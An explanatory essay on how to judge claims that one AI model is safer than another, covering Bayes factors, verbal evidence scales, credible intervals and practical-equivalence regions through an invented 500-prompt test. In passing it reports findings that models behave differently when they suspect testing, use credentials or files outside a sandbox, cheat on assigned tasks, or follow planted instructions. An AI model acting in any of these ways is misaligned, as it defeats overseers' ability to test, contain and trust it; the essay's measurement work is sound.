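# Standards of evidence for claiming that one AI model is safer than another

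## What the claim says and what could support it

People who say that one AI model is safer than another usually have in mind a test that gives both models the same prompts or tasks and compares how often each produces something harmful. For example, Anthropic published a comparison of two of its Claude models in which Claude Opus 5 responded harmlessly to 96.34% of a set of harmful requests and Claude Fable 5.1 to 94.67%.

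Whether such a result is strong evidence that one model is safer depends on the standard of evidence applied. Some statisticians ask how much more probable the result is under one hypothesis than under another. Others estimate the size of the difference, design tests that keep false claims rare, or decide how much evidence to require based on how harmful a mistake would be. People using different standards can judge the same result differently, partly because they are trying to answer different questions, so it helps to break the claim into its parts before judging the evidence.

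### Three claims in one word

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) separates descriptive, inferential and evaluative claims. The paper is about red teaming, in which testers attack an AI system to make it misbehave and report the share of attacks that succeed, but it explains the distinction with a drug trial. Researchers randomly assign patients to the standard treatment or a new one, and three years later 40% of the first group and 65% of the second are alive. "The second group had a higher survival rate" is a descriptive claim about those patients, and nobody will dispute it. "Patients in general survive longer on the new treatment" is an inferential claim, because it uses the two observed rates to estimate the unobserved rates in the wider population. "The new treatment is superior" is an evaluative claim. It requires both the inference and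 a judgement that three-year survival is the right measure, even though the drug may have side effects or cost more than most patients can pay.

The sentence "A is safer than B" can express three claims. The descriptive claim is that A scored lower on a particular test. The inferential claim is that A has a lower harm rate, meaning the probability that an AI model produces a harmful output on one trial, under a stated test procedure and scoring rule. This rate covers all the trials that the test prompts represent, most of which no tester will run. The evaluative claim is that A is safer without qualification.

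In the comparison above, Anthropic sent each AI model requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, with no system prompt (the standing instructions that a product places ahead of the user's message). When Anthropic repeated the test with the system prompt of its consumer product, claude.ai, the order reversed, with 99.53% harmless responses for Fable 5.1 and 98.54% for Opus 5. Both descriptive claims are true, but each supports conclusions only about the set-up that was tested. Neither set-up included the monitoring that Anthropic adds when it releases a model to the public.

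The evaluative step is even less well supported. Most of the gap on the bare AI models came from questions about illegal drugs, where Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then supply related practical detail. In one case it declined to name a dose for injection but described how to make an injection safer. The graders were deliberately strict and marked many such responses as failures, even ones that discouraged drug use. A reader who thinks advice on safer injection prevents harm could accept every number in the table and still deny that Fable 5.1 is the less safe model.

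Inference can also fail because an AI model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than earlier Claude models did, and that Anthropic acknowledged this makes the model's behavior in real use harder to predict. Adding more prompts of the same kind would measure the harm rate under test conditions more precisely but would not show how the model behaves elsewhere.

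Which AI model counts as safer can also depend on which harm is measured. The security company Gray Swan (2026) publishes a tracker with 17 benchmarks for comparing the safety of AI models. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best on the benchmark for cheating at assigned tasks, with a rate of 0.8% against 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. On resistance to malicious instructions planted in a model's input, Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists two of Google's Gemini 4 models among the best, with attacks succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. To rank these models by overall safety, someone has to decide how bad cheating is compared with following planted instructions, which can't be determined from the failure rates.

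Statistical standards of evidence apply almost entirely to the inferential claim. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this limit with a scoring rule that counts a response as undesirable whenever it contains the word "hibiscus". A tester could measure the rate of such responses very precisely, and show beyond reasonable doubt that it is lower for one AI model than for another, without learning anything about safety.

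### Safer than what, and by how much

Even if "safer" means only "has the lower harm rate", a tester making the inferential claim could be putting forward any of five hypotheses. Two of them need a margin, *m*, which is the smallest difference in harm rate that the tester thinks matters. The harm rates of AI models A and B are *a* and *b*, and *d* is the difference *b* − *a*, which is positive when A has the lower rate.

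| Hypothesis | In symbols | Who might want to test it |
|---|---|---|
| A is safer than B | *d* > 0 | Someone ranking the two, whatever the size of the gap |
| A is less safe than B | *d* < 0 | A developer checking whether a new release has got worse |
| A and B are equally safe | *d* = 0 | Someone who suspects that a change in training made no difference |
| A is safer by at least the margin | *d* ≥ *m* | A customer for whom switching is expensive |
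| A is not worse by more than the margin | *d* ≥ −*m* | A developer replacing B with a cheaper or more capable A |

These hypotheses overlap. If A is safer by at least the margin, then A is also safer, and not worse by more than the margin. Evidence can only distinguish between hypotheses that exclude each other, and "A is safer" has several possible alternatives. The alternative might be that A is less safe, that the two are exactly equal, or that A is not safer (*d* ≤ 0), which covers both. The phrase "evidence that A is safer" therefore has no fixed meaning until we specify the alternative.

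Anthropic tested its AI models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and counted how often each model used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security reports rates of 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 21% for the older Mythos 5.1. The difference between the first two is about four scenarios in 1,800. That is almost no evidence that Mythos 5.2 is safer than Opus 5.5 rather than equally safe, since two models with identical harm rates would often differ by that much by chance.

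If each scenario is treated as a separate trial, the same figures are strong evidence against the hypothesis that Mythos 5.2 is worse than Opus 5.5 by more than two percentage points, because a model that was really two points worse would very rarely come out slightly ahead over so many scenarios. They are also strong evidence against the hypothesis that Mythos 5.2 is safer by two points or more. It would therefore be correct to say both that there is strong evidence that Mythos 5.2 is no worse than Opus 5.5 by any margin that matters and that there is hardly any evidence that it is safer. The comparison with Mythos 5.1 is much less ambiguous, since a gap of almost 18 points is evidence that Mythos 5.2 is safer, and by more than a point or two.

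### Odds and Bayes' rule

"Heavily" and "next to nothing" need to be replaced with numbers, and the usual first step is to state probabilities as odds. Odds are the ratio of two probabilities. If one hypothesis has probability 0.75 and its only rival has 0.25, the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of the first. The probability of the first hypothesis is the first number divided by the sum of the two: 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75.

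The prior is the probability that someone gives a hypothesis before seeing the result, and the posterior is the probability they give it after taking the result into account. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability that the observed result would occur if the hypothesis were true. This is different from the probability that the hypothesis is true, and the likelihoods of two rival hypotheses need not add up to one.

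Bayes' rule connects the three. Let H be a hypothesis and D the data. The probability that H is true and D occurs is P(H) × P(D | H), where the upright bar means "given". It is also P(D) × P(H | D), because the order in which one considers the two makes no difference. Equating these and dividing by P(D) gives

P(H | D) = P(H) × P(D | H) / P(D).

Write this down once for a hypothesis H₁ and once for its rival H₂, divide the first line by the second, and the awkward term P(D) cancels:

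P(H₁ | D) / P(H₂ | D) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂)].

Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observed result is under the first hypothesis than under the second.

Suppose a warehouse stores large crates of light bulbs from two factories, North and South, and one crate has lost its label. In crates from North 30% of the bulbs are faulty, and in crates from South 10%. A clerk takes two bulbs at random from the unlabelled crate and finds both faulty. The probability of that result is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if the crate came from North and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if it came from South, so the likelihood ratio is 9 in favour of North. But the warehouse holds 18 crates from South for every one from North, so the prior odds that the crate came from North are 1 to 18. Multiplying by 9 gives posterior odds of 9 to 18, or 1 to 2, so the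 probability that the crate came from North is one third.

Counting crates gives the same answer. Out of 1,900 crates, 100 come from North and 1,800 from South. If the clerk drew two bulbs from each, about 9 North crates and 18 South crates would yield two faulty bulbs, so about one third of those 27 crates would come from North.

A third factory shows again that whether evidence supports a hypothesis depends on the alternative. In crates from East, 60% of the bulbs are faulty, so the probability of drawing two faulty bulbs is 0.36, four times the figure for North. Two faulty bulbs therefore favour North over South by a factor of 9, but favour East over North by a factor of 4.

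"A is safer than B" is harder to evaluate than "the crate came from North" because it doesn't give the evidence a single probability. Knowing the factory fixes the probability of drawing two faulty bulbs, but knowing only that *d* is greater than zero leaves the probability of the test result largely open. A's harm rate might be lower than B's by half of B's rate or by a thousandth of it, and the probability of the result differs in each case. Bayes factors, which generalise the likelihood ratio, handle this by averaging over the possible harm rates, and much of the disagreement about them concerns the weights in that average.

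The word "model" has two meanings in this field. Statisticians often use it for a hypothesis that assigns probabilities to data, and by "model comparison" they mean comparing two such hypotheses. A safety test compares two AI models, and each hypothesis is a statement about both of them. For example, the hypothesis that two AI models have equal harm rates is a single model in the statistician's sense.

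### Strength of evidence and degree of belief

The likelihood ratio in the warehouse is 9 however many crates of each kind are in stock, but the posterior depends on the stock. If North and South had supplied equal numbers of crates, the prior odds would have been 1 to 1, and the clerk would have ended with odds of 9 to 1, a 90% probability for North instead of one third. Two clerks who disagree about the stock can therefore disagree about where the crate came from and still agree that the evidence from the two bulbs multiplies the odds for North by 9.

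So the strength of the evidence that A is safer can differ greatly from the probability that A is safer. Strong evidence may leave a hypothesis improbable, as it did for the North factory at prior odds of 1 to 18. Conversely, suppose someone is 99% sure that a developer's new AI model is safer than the old one, and then runs a test whose result was equally probable whether or not the new model is safer. That person is still 99% sure afterwards. If they announce 99% confidence when publishing the test, readers may wrongly credit the test for that confidence.

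The strength of the evidence is worth publishing separately because readers of a safety test have different prior beliefs. The developer knows how it trained the new AI model and may have good reason to expect an improvement; an outside evaluator who has seen earlier releases get worse may not. Each can multiply their own prior odds by the published likelihood ratio. Likelihood ratios from independent tests can also be multiplied together. If the clerk draws a third bulb and it too is faulty, the likelihood ratio triples to 27, and the odds for North rise from 1 to 2 to 3 to 2. However, someone choosing between two AI models needs more than the likelihood ratio, because the choice depends on how probable it is that A is safer and on the consequences if that belief is wrong.

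### A test with 500 prompts

The standards are easiest to compare on a single set of results, so here is an invented example with simple arithmetic. A tester draws 500 prompts at random from a much larger pool and gives each prompt once to model A and once to model B. A judge, which may be a person, a rule or another AI model, marks each output as harmful or not. A model "fails" on a prompt if its output is harmful.

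| | B fails | B does not fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A fails** | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| **A does not fail** | 12 | 483 | 495 |
| **Total** | 15 | 485 | 500 |

A failed on 5 of 500 prompts, or 1.0%, and B failed on 15, or 3.0%. These are observed rates; the harm rates *a* and *b* over the whole pool remain unknown. Because both AI models received the same prompts, the results are paired. The models had the same outcome on 486 prompts (both failed on 3 and neither failed on 483) and different outcomes on the other 14 (only B failed on 12 and only A failed on 2). A table of overall rates, such as the one Anthropic published for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, gives only the equivalent of the 5 and the 15, and readers cannot work out the 12 and the 2 from those totals.

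## Grading evidence with Bayes factors and verbal scales

A Bayes factor extends the likelihood ratio to hypotheses that allow many harm rates, such as "A is safer than B". For each hypothesis, the tester calculates the probability of the result at every harm rate the hypothesis allows, then averages those probabilities, weighted by the prior. The Bayes factor is the average for one hypothesis divided by the average for the other.

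Suppose the warehouse clerk compares "the crate came from North" with "the crate came from somewhere else", meaning South or East. Two faulty bulbs have probability 0.09 if the crate is from North, 0.01 if it is from South and 0.36 if it is from East. If South and East supply equal numbers of crates, the average probability for "somewhere else" is 0.185, and the two bulbs favour that hypothesis by a factor of about 2. If we change only the weights within that hypothesis, so that South supplies 18 crates for every one from East, the average falls to about 0.028 and the same two bulbs favour North by a factor of about 3.

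Harm rates can take any value between 0 and 1, so the average becomes an integral. Write θ for the unknown rate or rates, and π(θ | H) for the prior weights that hypothesis H gives them. Then

P(D | H) = ∫ P(D | θ, H) π(θ | H) dθ,

and the Bayes factor for H₁ over H₂ is P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂). As Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, point out, multiplying the prior odds by this number gives the posterior odds, just as with a likelihood ratio.

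*A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper, 2026) uses an imagined dispute to explain why one should average over possible rates instead of using the rate that fits the data best. Nine of a political scientist's twelve pieces of evidence favour her theory, and she wants to assume that exactly nine twelfths of all existing evidence does too, because that assumption makes her result most probable. A critic objects that she picked the value after seeing the count. They agree to average the probability of her result over all the values her theory allows, with weights fixed before she collects any evidence. A vague hypothesis then spreads its probability over many possible results, which leaves less for the one that occurs.

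### The case for the Bayes factor

The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys developed the method in the 1930s, starting from a problem close to that of comparing two AI models. *Some Tests of Significance, Treated by the Theory of Probability* (Jeffreys, 1935) begins with two populations that an observer has sampled for some property. Researchers usually called a difference significant if it exceeded a certain multiple of its standard error (a measure of how much the estimate would vary by chance), and Jeffreys thought the choice of multiple rather arbitrary.

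In *Theory of Probability*, first published in 1939, Jeffreys objected to tests that add up the probabilities of all results at least as extreme as the one observed. He argued that such a test may reject a true hypothesis because it "has not predicted observable results that have not occurred". A Bayes factor uses only the probability of the result that did occur. Morey, Romeijn and Rouder make the related argument that significance tests and confidence intervals are meant to support decisions such as rejecting a hypothesis, whereas researchers often want a measure of evidence, which the Bayes factor provides.

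A Bayes factor can also provide evidence that two rates are equal. Kass and Raftery describe biologists who thought that a mutation in one strain of *E. coli* arose through an error-prone form of DNA repair. If they were right, the mutation would be equally common in two cell lines. They found nearly equal proportions, and a standard test did not reject equality. But the test could not measure how strongly the data supported equality. A developer who believes that a change in training did not affect the harm rate has the same problem.

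Kass met the problem again when he collected basketball player Larry Bird's shooting record over 44 games to see whether Bird had good and bad days. The record was consistent with a constant shooting percentage, but that may have been because the percentage was constant or because 44 games were too few to reveal the variation. A Bayes factor distinguishes the two cases because it stays near 1 when the data are uninformative and clearly favours constancy when they support it.

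A Bayes factor can also compare two hypotheses when neither is true. Kass and Raftery show that its logarithm is the difference between the two hypotheses' forecasting scores. Each hypothesis yields a probability for the first observation, then for the second given the first, and so on, and its score is higher when it gives higher probabilities to what happens. The scores can therefore rank two hypotheses even if both forecast poorly. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) warns in its 2015 guideline for forensic scientists on reporting evidence in court that a likelihood ratio compares only the two stated hypotheses, and that both may be false.

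### Weight of evidence

In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good asks what form a measure of evidential strength could take. He assumes that anyone who knows the measure and the prior probability can work out the posterior. He also assumes that the measure depends only on how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true and how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. It follows that the measure must rise and fall with the ratio of those two probabilities. For the strengths of separate pieces of evidence to add up, the measure must be the logarithm of that ratio.

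Good uses the same reasoning to argue against measuring evidence by how much it raises the probability of a hypothesis. A Bayes factor of 3 raises the probability from 50% to 75%, but no finite Bayes factor can raise it from 75% to 100%. Measuring by the increase in probability would treat the evidence for both shifts as equally strong.

Turing called the ratio simply "the factor". His team's method used sheets printed in the town of Banbury, so he named the unit of weight a ban, which corresponds to a factor of 10. A tenth of a ban is a deciban:

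weight in decibans = 10 × log₁₀(Bayes factor).

A factor of 2 is about 3 decibans, a factor of 5 about 7, and a factor of 20 about 13. Evidence for the other hypothesis has a negative weight. In Good's example, a die is either fair or loaded to show a six one third of the time. Each six doubles the odds that the die is loaded, adding 3 decibans, and any other number multiplies them by 4/5, subtracting about 1. A gambler can add these up in their head. Good believed one deciban, a factor of about 5/4, was roughly the smallest change in evidence that a person can notice.

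Good notes that weights of evidence can simply be added only if the pieces of evidence are independent under each hypothesis, which usually means that each hypothesis has to fix its probabilities exactly. The hypothesis that a die is "loaded to show a six one third of the time" does this. If the die is only said to be "loaded to some unknown degree", early throws change what one should expect of later ones. "A and B have different harm rates" also leaves the rates open, so a tester who runs two batches of prompts has to update the probabilities of the possible rates after the first batch before calculating the factor for the second.

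Multiplication also compounds mistakes. López and colleagues imagine a researcher with twelve documents about the collapse of a democracy. She judges eight of them five times as probable under her theory as under its rival, one secret memo fifty times as probable, and the remaining three five times as probable under the rival. Multiplying these ratios gives 156,250 to 1 in favour of her theory. A colleague who agrees about which side each document favours, but puts the memo at 2 to 1 and the other eleven at 1.5 to 1, gets about 15 to 1. Safety testers have an advantage here because they can calculate the probabilities from counts.

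### Three Bayes factors from one test

In the invented test, A failed on 5 of 500 prompts and B failed on 15 of the same 500. A tester who has only these totals might treat them as two separate samples and compare the hypothesis that both AI models share one unknown harm rate with the alternative that each has its own independent rate. Suppose the tester gives every unknown rate a uniform prior, which weights all values from 0 to 1 equally.

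A uniform prior makes every number of failures from 0 to 500 equally probable. Under the alternative, then, each pair of totals has the same probability:

P(D | different) = 1/501² ≈ 0.0000040.

Under equality, the 1,000 outputs behave as one pool, and every total from 0 to 1,000 is equally probable. Given a total of 20 failures, one also needs the probability that 5 fall to A and 15 to B. With C(n, k) standing for the number of ways to choose k things from n,

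P(D | equal) = (1/1001) × C(500, 5) × C(500, 15) / C(1000, 20) ≈ 0.0142/1001 ≈ 0.0000142.

The second probability is about 3.6 times the first, so by this calculation, a test in which B failed three times as often as A is evidence that the two are equally safe.

This counterintuitive result follows from the alternative hypothesis's prior, which draws the two rates independently from a uniform distribution. Rates drawn this way differ by 33 percentage points on average, so the alternative puts most of its weight on gaps far larger than the two points the tester observed, and little on pairs of low, similar rates. A different prior would change the result. *Bayesian Tests of Two Proportions*, a tutorial on this kind of comparison, recommends priors that link the two rates, so that evidence about one also informs the estimate of the other.

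The calculation also wrongly assumes that A's and B's failures are unrelated. If they were, the expected number of shared failures across the 500 prompts would be 0.15. There were 3, so some prompts are evidently harder for both.

A tester who has the full table can keep the pairing. The 486 prompts on which A and B had the same outcome do not favour either one, which leaves the 14 on which only one failed. Let θ be the probability that a one-sided failure of this kind belongs to B. The probability that only B fails on a prompt, minus the probability that only A fails, is exactly *b* − *a*. So θ is one half if the harm rates are equal, and more than one half if B's is higher. B had 12 of the 14:

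P(12 of 14 | equal) = C(14, 12) / 2¹⁴ = 91/16,384 ≈ 0.0056.

If the rates differ and θ has a uniform prior, every count from 0 to 14 is equally probable:

P(12 of 14 | different) = 1/15 ≈ 0.0667.

The Bayes factor is 12.0 in favour of a difference. Jeffreys used this same construction to test whether a chance is even.

Kass and Raftery's forecasting contest is another way to calculate the same number. A forecaster who believes the models are equal gives each new one-sided failure a probability of one half of belonging to B, whatever has happened so far. A forecaster who believes they differ, and starts from the uniform prior, also begins at one half but updates after each failure. If B has had *s* of the first *n* one-sided failures, this second forecaster gives B a probability of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) for the next. That is 2/3 if the first failure was B's, and 3/4 if the first two were. Multiplying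 the second forecaster's probabilities for all 14 failures gives the observed sequence a probability of 1 in 1,365, whatever order the failures came in. The first forecaster's probabilities give it 1 in 16,384, which is 12 times smaller.

The pairing also shows why factors from separate batches do not simply multiply. If the 14 are split into two batches of seven, with B failing on six in each, each batch alone gives a factor of about 2.3, and the product is only 5.2. The product leaves out the evidence that the second batch confirmed what the first suggested, which the tester captures only by updating on the first batch before assessing the second.

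Neither hypothesis so far says which AI model is worse. If the tester expected B to be worse before running the test, the uniform prior should cover only values of θ above one half, with double the density:

P(12 of 14 | B worse) = 2 × ∫ from ½ to 1 of C(14, 12) θ¹² (1 − θ)² dθ ≈ 0.133.

Dividing this by 0.0056 gives a Bayes factor of about 24 in favour of "B is worse" over equality. The factor of 12 for a difference in either direction is the average of this 24 and the factor of about 0.09 for "A is worse". A tester who chooses the direction after seeing the result therefore doubles the apparent evidence without any new data.

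López and colleagues use the one-sided construction as the cautious end of a range, because it compares a theory with the most favourable version of its rival. At the other end, they also average over the rival's values. Here that means comparing "B is worse" with "A is worse". The factor rises to about 270 because the comparison no longer includes equality, under which the result was much more probable than under "A is worse".

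Fourteen one-sided failures can provide far more evidence for a difference than for equality. If all 14 had belonged to B, the Bayes factor for a difference would have been about 1,090. The best possible result for equality, seven each, would have favoured equality by a factor of only 3.1. Jeffreys noticed the same asymmetry in his tables and concluded that we can learn little that is new from small samples of counts. A developer therefore needs many more one-sided failures to show that two AI models are equally safe than to show that they differ.

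### Four scales for the same numbers

The four scales below translate Bayes factors into words. Jeffreys made the first, and Kass and Raftery adapted it to make the second. StatLect's *Jeffreys' scale* gives the third, a version that Michael Lee and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers published in a 2014 textbook on Bayesian methods for cognitive science. The fourth is ENFSI's.

| Scale | Grades, by size of the Bayes factor |
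|---|---|
| Jeffreys | Not worth more than a bare mention (1–3.2), substantial (3.2–10), strong (10–32), very strong (32–100), decisive (above 100) |
| Kass and Raftery | Not worth more than a bare mention (1–3), positive (3–20), strong (20–150), very strong (above 150) |
| Lee and Wagenmakers | Anecdotal (1–3), moderate (3–10), strong (10–30), very strong (30–100), extreme (above 100) |
| ENFSI | Weak (2–10), moderate (10–100), moderately strong (100–1,000), strong (1,000–10,000), very strong (10,000–1,000,000), extremely strong (above 1,000,000) |

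"Strong" evidence starts at 10 on two of these scales, at 20 on another and at 1,000 on the last. The three results from the invented test get the following grades on each scale.

| Comparison | Bayes factor | Decibans | Jeffreys | Kass and Raftery | Lee and Wagenmakers | ENFSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality over a difference, samples treated as independent | 3.6 | 5.5 | Substantial | Positive | Moderate | Weak |
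| A difference over equality, pairing kept | 12.0 | 10.8 | Strong | Positive | Strong | Moderate |
| "B is worse" over equality, pairing kept | 24 | 13.8 | Strong | Strong | Strong | Moderate |

The first use of "substantial" departs slightly from Jeffreys's scheme, which grades evidence against the null hypothesis (here, equality) but puts all evidence in its favour into a single grade. Later users apply his labels to evidence both for and against the null.

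### Where the cut-offs come from

Jeffreys placed his boundaries at half-powers of ten (1, 3.2, 10, 32 and 100) for practical reasons. He thought odds of about 3 to 1 were hardly worth mentioning in support of a new discovery. From 10 to 1 upwards, he thought a scientist could be strongly confident that a result would survive later investigation, and at 100 to 1 he would reject the null hypothesis unconditionally. He did not think the number needed to be precise, and he expected that an error of a factor of 3 would seldom affect what anyone did next. He also observed that other scientists spoke of results at the 5% significance level much as he would speak of a factor of 3.2, and of results at the 1% level as he would of a factor of 10, so his wording matched theirs, at least for samples of moderate size.

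He also assumed that the two hypotheses were equally probable at the start, in which case the Bayes factor equals the posterior odds. Calling a factor of 100 "decisive" makes sense on that assumption, but not for a hypothesis that starts at odds of 1 to 1,000, because the factor raises those odds only to 1 to 10.

Kass and Raftery call Jeffreys's categories a rough description of scientific standards. Their own version uses twice the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor, which puts it on the same scale as some familiar test statistics, and raises the Bayes factor required for "strong" evidence from 10 to 20. The only other justification they give is that the categories seem appropriate "from our own experience". They accept that some contexts may call for different standards, and cite the forensic scientist Ian Evett, who argued that forensic evidence could settle a criminal trial on its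 own only if it left the odds of guilt at 1,000 to 1 or more.

Lee and Wagenmakers changed even less, rounding two of the boundaries and replacing some of the words. StatLect reports that they chose "moderate" for a factor between 3 and 10 because they thought "substantial" sounded too decisive.

ENFSI offers its scale only as an illustration and lets laboratories vary the terms and the steps, but it insists that each laboratory use one scale for every kind of evidence, so that "strong" means the same for glass fragments as for DNA. This helps explain why the scale has to run past a million. Courts also have reason to want large numbers because the odds of guilt can start very low. Good points out that the initial probability of guilt is far smaller for someone the police might have picked from anywhere in the world than for someone known to live in the town where the crime happened. A tester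 comparing two AI models will often start much closer to even odds, and so can reach a confident conclusion on evidence that ENFSI would call moderate.

The US Scientific Working Group on DNA Analysis Methods (SWGDAM) set the boundaries of its verbal categories partly by looking at where misleading results, such as a likelihood ratio above 1 for a person whose DNA is not in the sample, most often fall. AI testers could do something similar by running the same AI model against itself many times, seeing how large the Bayes factors for a difference become, and choosing words accordingly. Even so, SWGDAM describes verbal scales as conventions that arise through consensus. That is a fair description of all of them, because probability theory doesn't determine whether a Bayes factor of 10 should be called strong.

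### How readers take the words

A convention works only if readers share it. Slides on forensic reporting from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology list different ways readers might interpret a likelihood ratio of 200. One reader calls it very strong because ratios in that field are usually smaller, another calls it very weak because a DNA laboratory would discard it, and a third goes by its position in the table, fourth of six. On the scales above, 200 is "decisive", "very strong", "extreme" or "moderately strong".

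ENFSI warns that a statement such as "the findings provide weak support for the first proposition" can sound like support for the other side, when it means that the findings are up to ten times more probable if the first proposition is true than if the alternative is. It tells scientists to name the alternative explicitly and add a comment if the reader might be misled. It also gives a second wording for each grade that compares the probabilities directly, so a result in the lowest grade is "slightly more probable" under one hypothesis than under the other, and one in the "strong" grade is "much more probable". Psychologists have run many experiments on how jurors understand expert testimony, but these have not established which words or numbers best convey a likelihood ratio. Readers of a safety report may therefore not understand "moderate evidence" as its author meant it.

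### Numbers before labels

Critics of verbal scales object that labels divide a continuous quantity into categories, and that readers then treat the boundaries as real. In the invented test, changing the result on one prompt can change the label on Jeffreys's scale. In the calculation that treated the samples as independent, one more failure by B would have cut the factor for equality from 3.6 ("substantial") to 2.3 ("not worth more than a bare mention"). The paired result is even more sensitive to a single prompt. If one of B's 12 one-sided failures had been A's instead, the factor for a difference would have dropped from 12 (strong) to 3.0 (a bare mention). If one of A's two had been B's, it would have risen to 78 (very strong).

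Defenders of the scales reply that the number should come first. ENFSI requires the scientist to choose the word from the likelihood ratio and to report at least the ratio's order of magnitude. It adds that ratios of 999 and 1,001 differ only trivially, although they fall in different grades. SWGDAM advises laboratories to print the whole scale beside any word they use. With these precautions, a reader who dislikes the author's labels can ignore them.

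That answers the complaint about boxes, but a label also leaves out the hypotheses and the priors. "Strong evidence" from the 500 prompts might mean strong evidence of some difference or that B is worse, and a tester with other priors could use the same prompts to report evidence of equality. So a useful report has to state the two hypotheses and the priors along with the factor. People also tend to go back to thresholds once they have the number. For example, López and colleagues ask for a factor of at least 20 in the less cautious of their two calculations, which at even prior odds leaves the rival theory with a probability just under the traditional 5%.

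Even a fully documented Bayes factor may not show how much safer A is. The paired calculation used only the 14 prompts on which exactly one of the two AI models failed. If those 14 had come from a test of 500,000 prompts, the factor would still have been 12.0, but the observed gap between the models would have been 0.002 percentage points instead of 2.

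## Estimating the size of the difference instead

Many Bayesian statisticians would estimate how much two AI models differ in safety rather than test whether they are equally safe. Models with different training almost never have exactly the same harm rate, so a large enough test will nearly always find a difference, and a customer learns little from hearing that one exists. The statistician Andrew Gelman and the psychologist John Kruschke both criticise tests of exactly zero difference for this reason. In *Bayesian Estimation Supersedes the t Test* (2013), Kruschke proposes reporting the whole posterior distribution of the difference, which shows how large the difference probably is and how uncertain the estimate is.

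In *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026), people rated the harmfulness of four AI models' responses to 363 hostile prompts. The odds of a more harmful rating were 1.3 times as high for GPT-5 as for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (95% interval 1.2 to 1.4), and 9.6 times as high for Pixtral Large (9.0 to 10.4). Both intervals exclude equal odds, so testing only whether the models differed would have given the same result for both comparisons and missed how much larger the second difference was.

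### The posterior for the difference

Suppose again that a tester has only the totals from the invented test (5 failures for A and 15 for B), treats them as independent samples and gives each harm rate a uniform prior. After *k* failures in *n* prompts, the posterior for a harm rate is a beta distribution, a standard family of curves on the range from 0 to 1:

harm rate ~ Beta(*k* + 1, *n* − *k* + 1), with mean (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

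A's posterior is Beta(6, 496), with a mean of 1.2%, and B's is Beta(16, 486), with a mean of 3.2%. The means are slightly above the observed rates because the uniform prior has the same effect as adding two prompts, one failed and one passed.

To compare the two, a computer can draw a harm rate for each model from its posterior, subtract one from the other, and repeat this thousands of times. The share of draws in which A's rate is lower estimates the posterior probability that A has the lower rate, which here is 0.987, or odds of about 79 to 1.

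The difference averages 2.0 percentage points across the draws. The two posteriors have standard deviations of 0.48 and 0.78 points, so the standard deviation of the difference is √(0.48² + 0.78²) ≈ 0.92 points. If we approximate the posterior of the difference by a normal curve, there is a 95% posterior probability that the true difference lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the average, between about 0.2 and 3.8 points. This range is called a 95% credible interval. The probability that the difference exceeds one point is about 0.86, and that it exceeds two points, about 0.5.

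So the tester can be nearly sure that A has the lower harm rate and still not know whether the gap is trivial or almost four points. A tester who has the full table can keep the results paired and use a uniform prior over the four possible outcomes for each prompt. This narrows the interval somewhat, to between 0.4 and 3.5 points, and raises the probability that A has the lower rate to 0.996.

### Why the same data also favoured equality

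The same totals and uniform priors gave a Bayes factor of 3.6 in favour of equal harm rates. This is compatible with the odds of 79 to 1, which compare only "A's rate is lower" with "A's rate is higher". Those odds leave out exact equality because a continuous prior gives zero probability to any single value of the difference.

The Bayes factor for equality is the probability density at zero after the test divided by the density there before it. The uniform priors allowed differences anywhere from −100 to +100 points, so the density at zero started at only about 1% per point. The test ruled out nearly all the large differences and concentrated the probability between about 0 and 4 points. Zero is at the edge of that range, but the density there still rose to 3.6% per point, which gives a Bayes factor of about 3.6 in favor of equality. The density near two points rose much more, to about 43%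 per point, but this has little effect on the Bayes factor because the prior is spread so widely.

Suppose someone gives exact equality a prior probability of one half and spreads the other half over unequal rates with the uniform priors. After the test, their probabilities are 0.78 for equality, 0.22 for "A is safer" and 0.003 for "B is safer". Whether A is probably safer therefore depends on whether exact equality deserved so much prior probability. Gelman and Kruschke would say that it did not for two differently trained AI models.

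### A region of practical equivalence

Someone who has estimated the difference may still need to decide whether it matters. Kruschke's method uses a region of practical equivalence (ROPE), a range of differences around zero that count as too small to matter. For harm rates, it runs from −*m* to *m*, where *m* is the margin. *Bayesian Hodges-Lehmann tests for statistical equivalence in the two-sample setting* lists several names for the same idea from other fields, including "indifference zone" and "good-enough belt". Machine-learning researchers have used the idea since at least 2016, when *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, by Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, calculated the posterior probability that two classifiers are practically equivalent in accuracy.

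*Making 'null effects' informative* quotes Kruschke's decision rule, which uses the 95% highest density interval, the credible interval made up of the most probable values. If the whole interval lies outside the region of practical equivalence, the tester concludes that there is a difference. If it lies entirely inside, the tester accepts that the two models are equivalent for practical purposes. Otherwise, the tester remains undecided.

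For the 500 prompts, the interval of 0.2 to 3.8 points can produce any of the three verdicts, depending on the margin. With a margin of a tenth of a point, the interval is entirely outside the region, so A and B count as different. With a margin of one point, the tester is undecided, and with a margin of four points, A and B count as practically equivalent. Four points would be an odd margin for AI models that fail 1% and 3% of the time, but the rule allows it.

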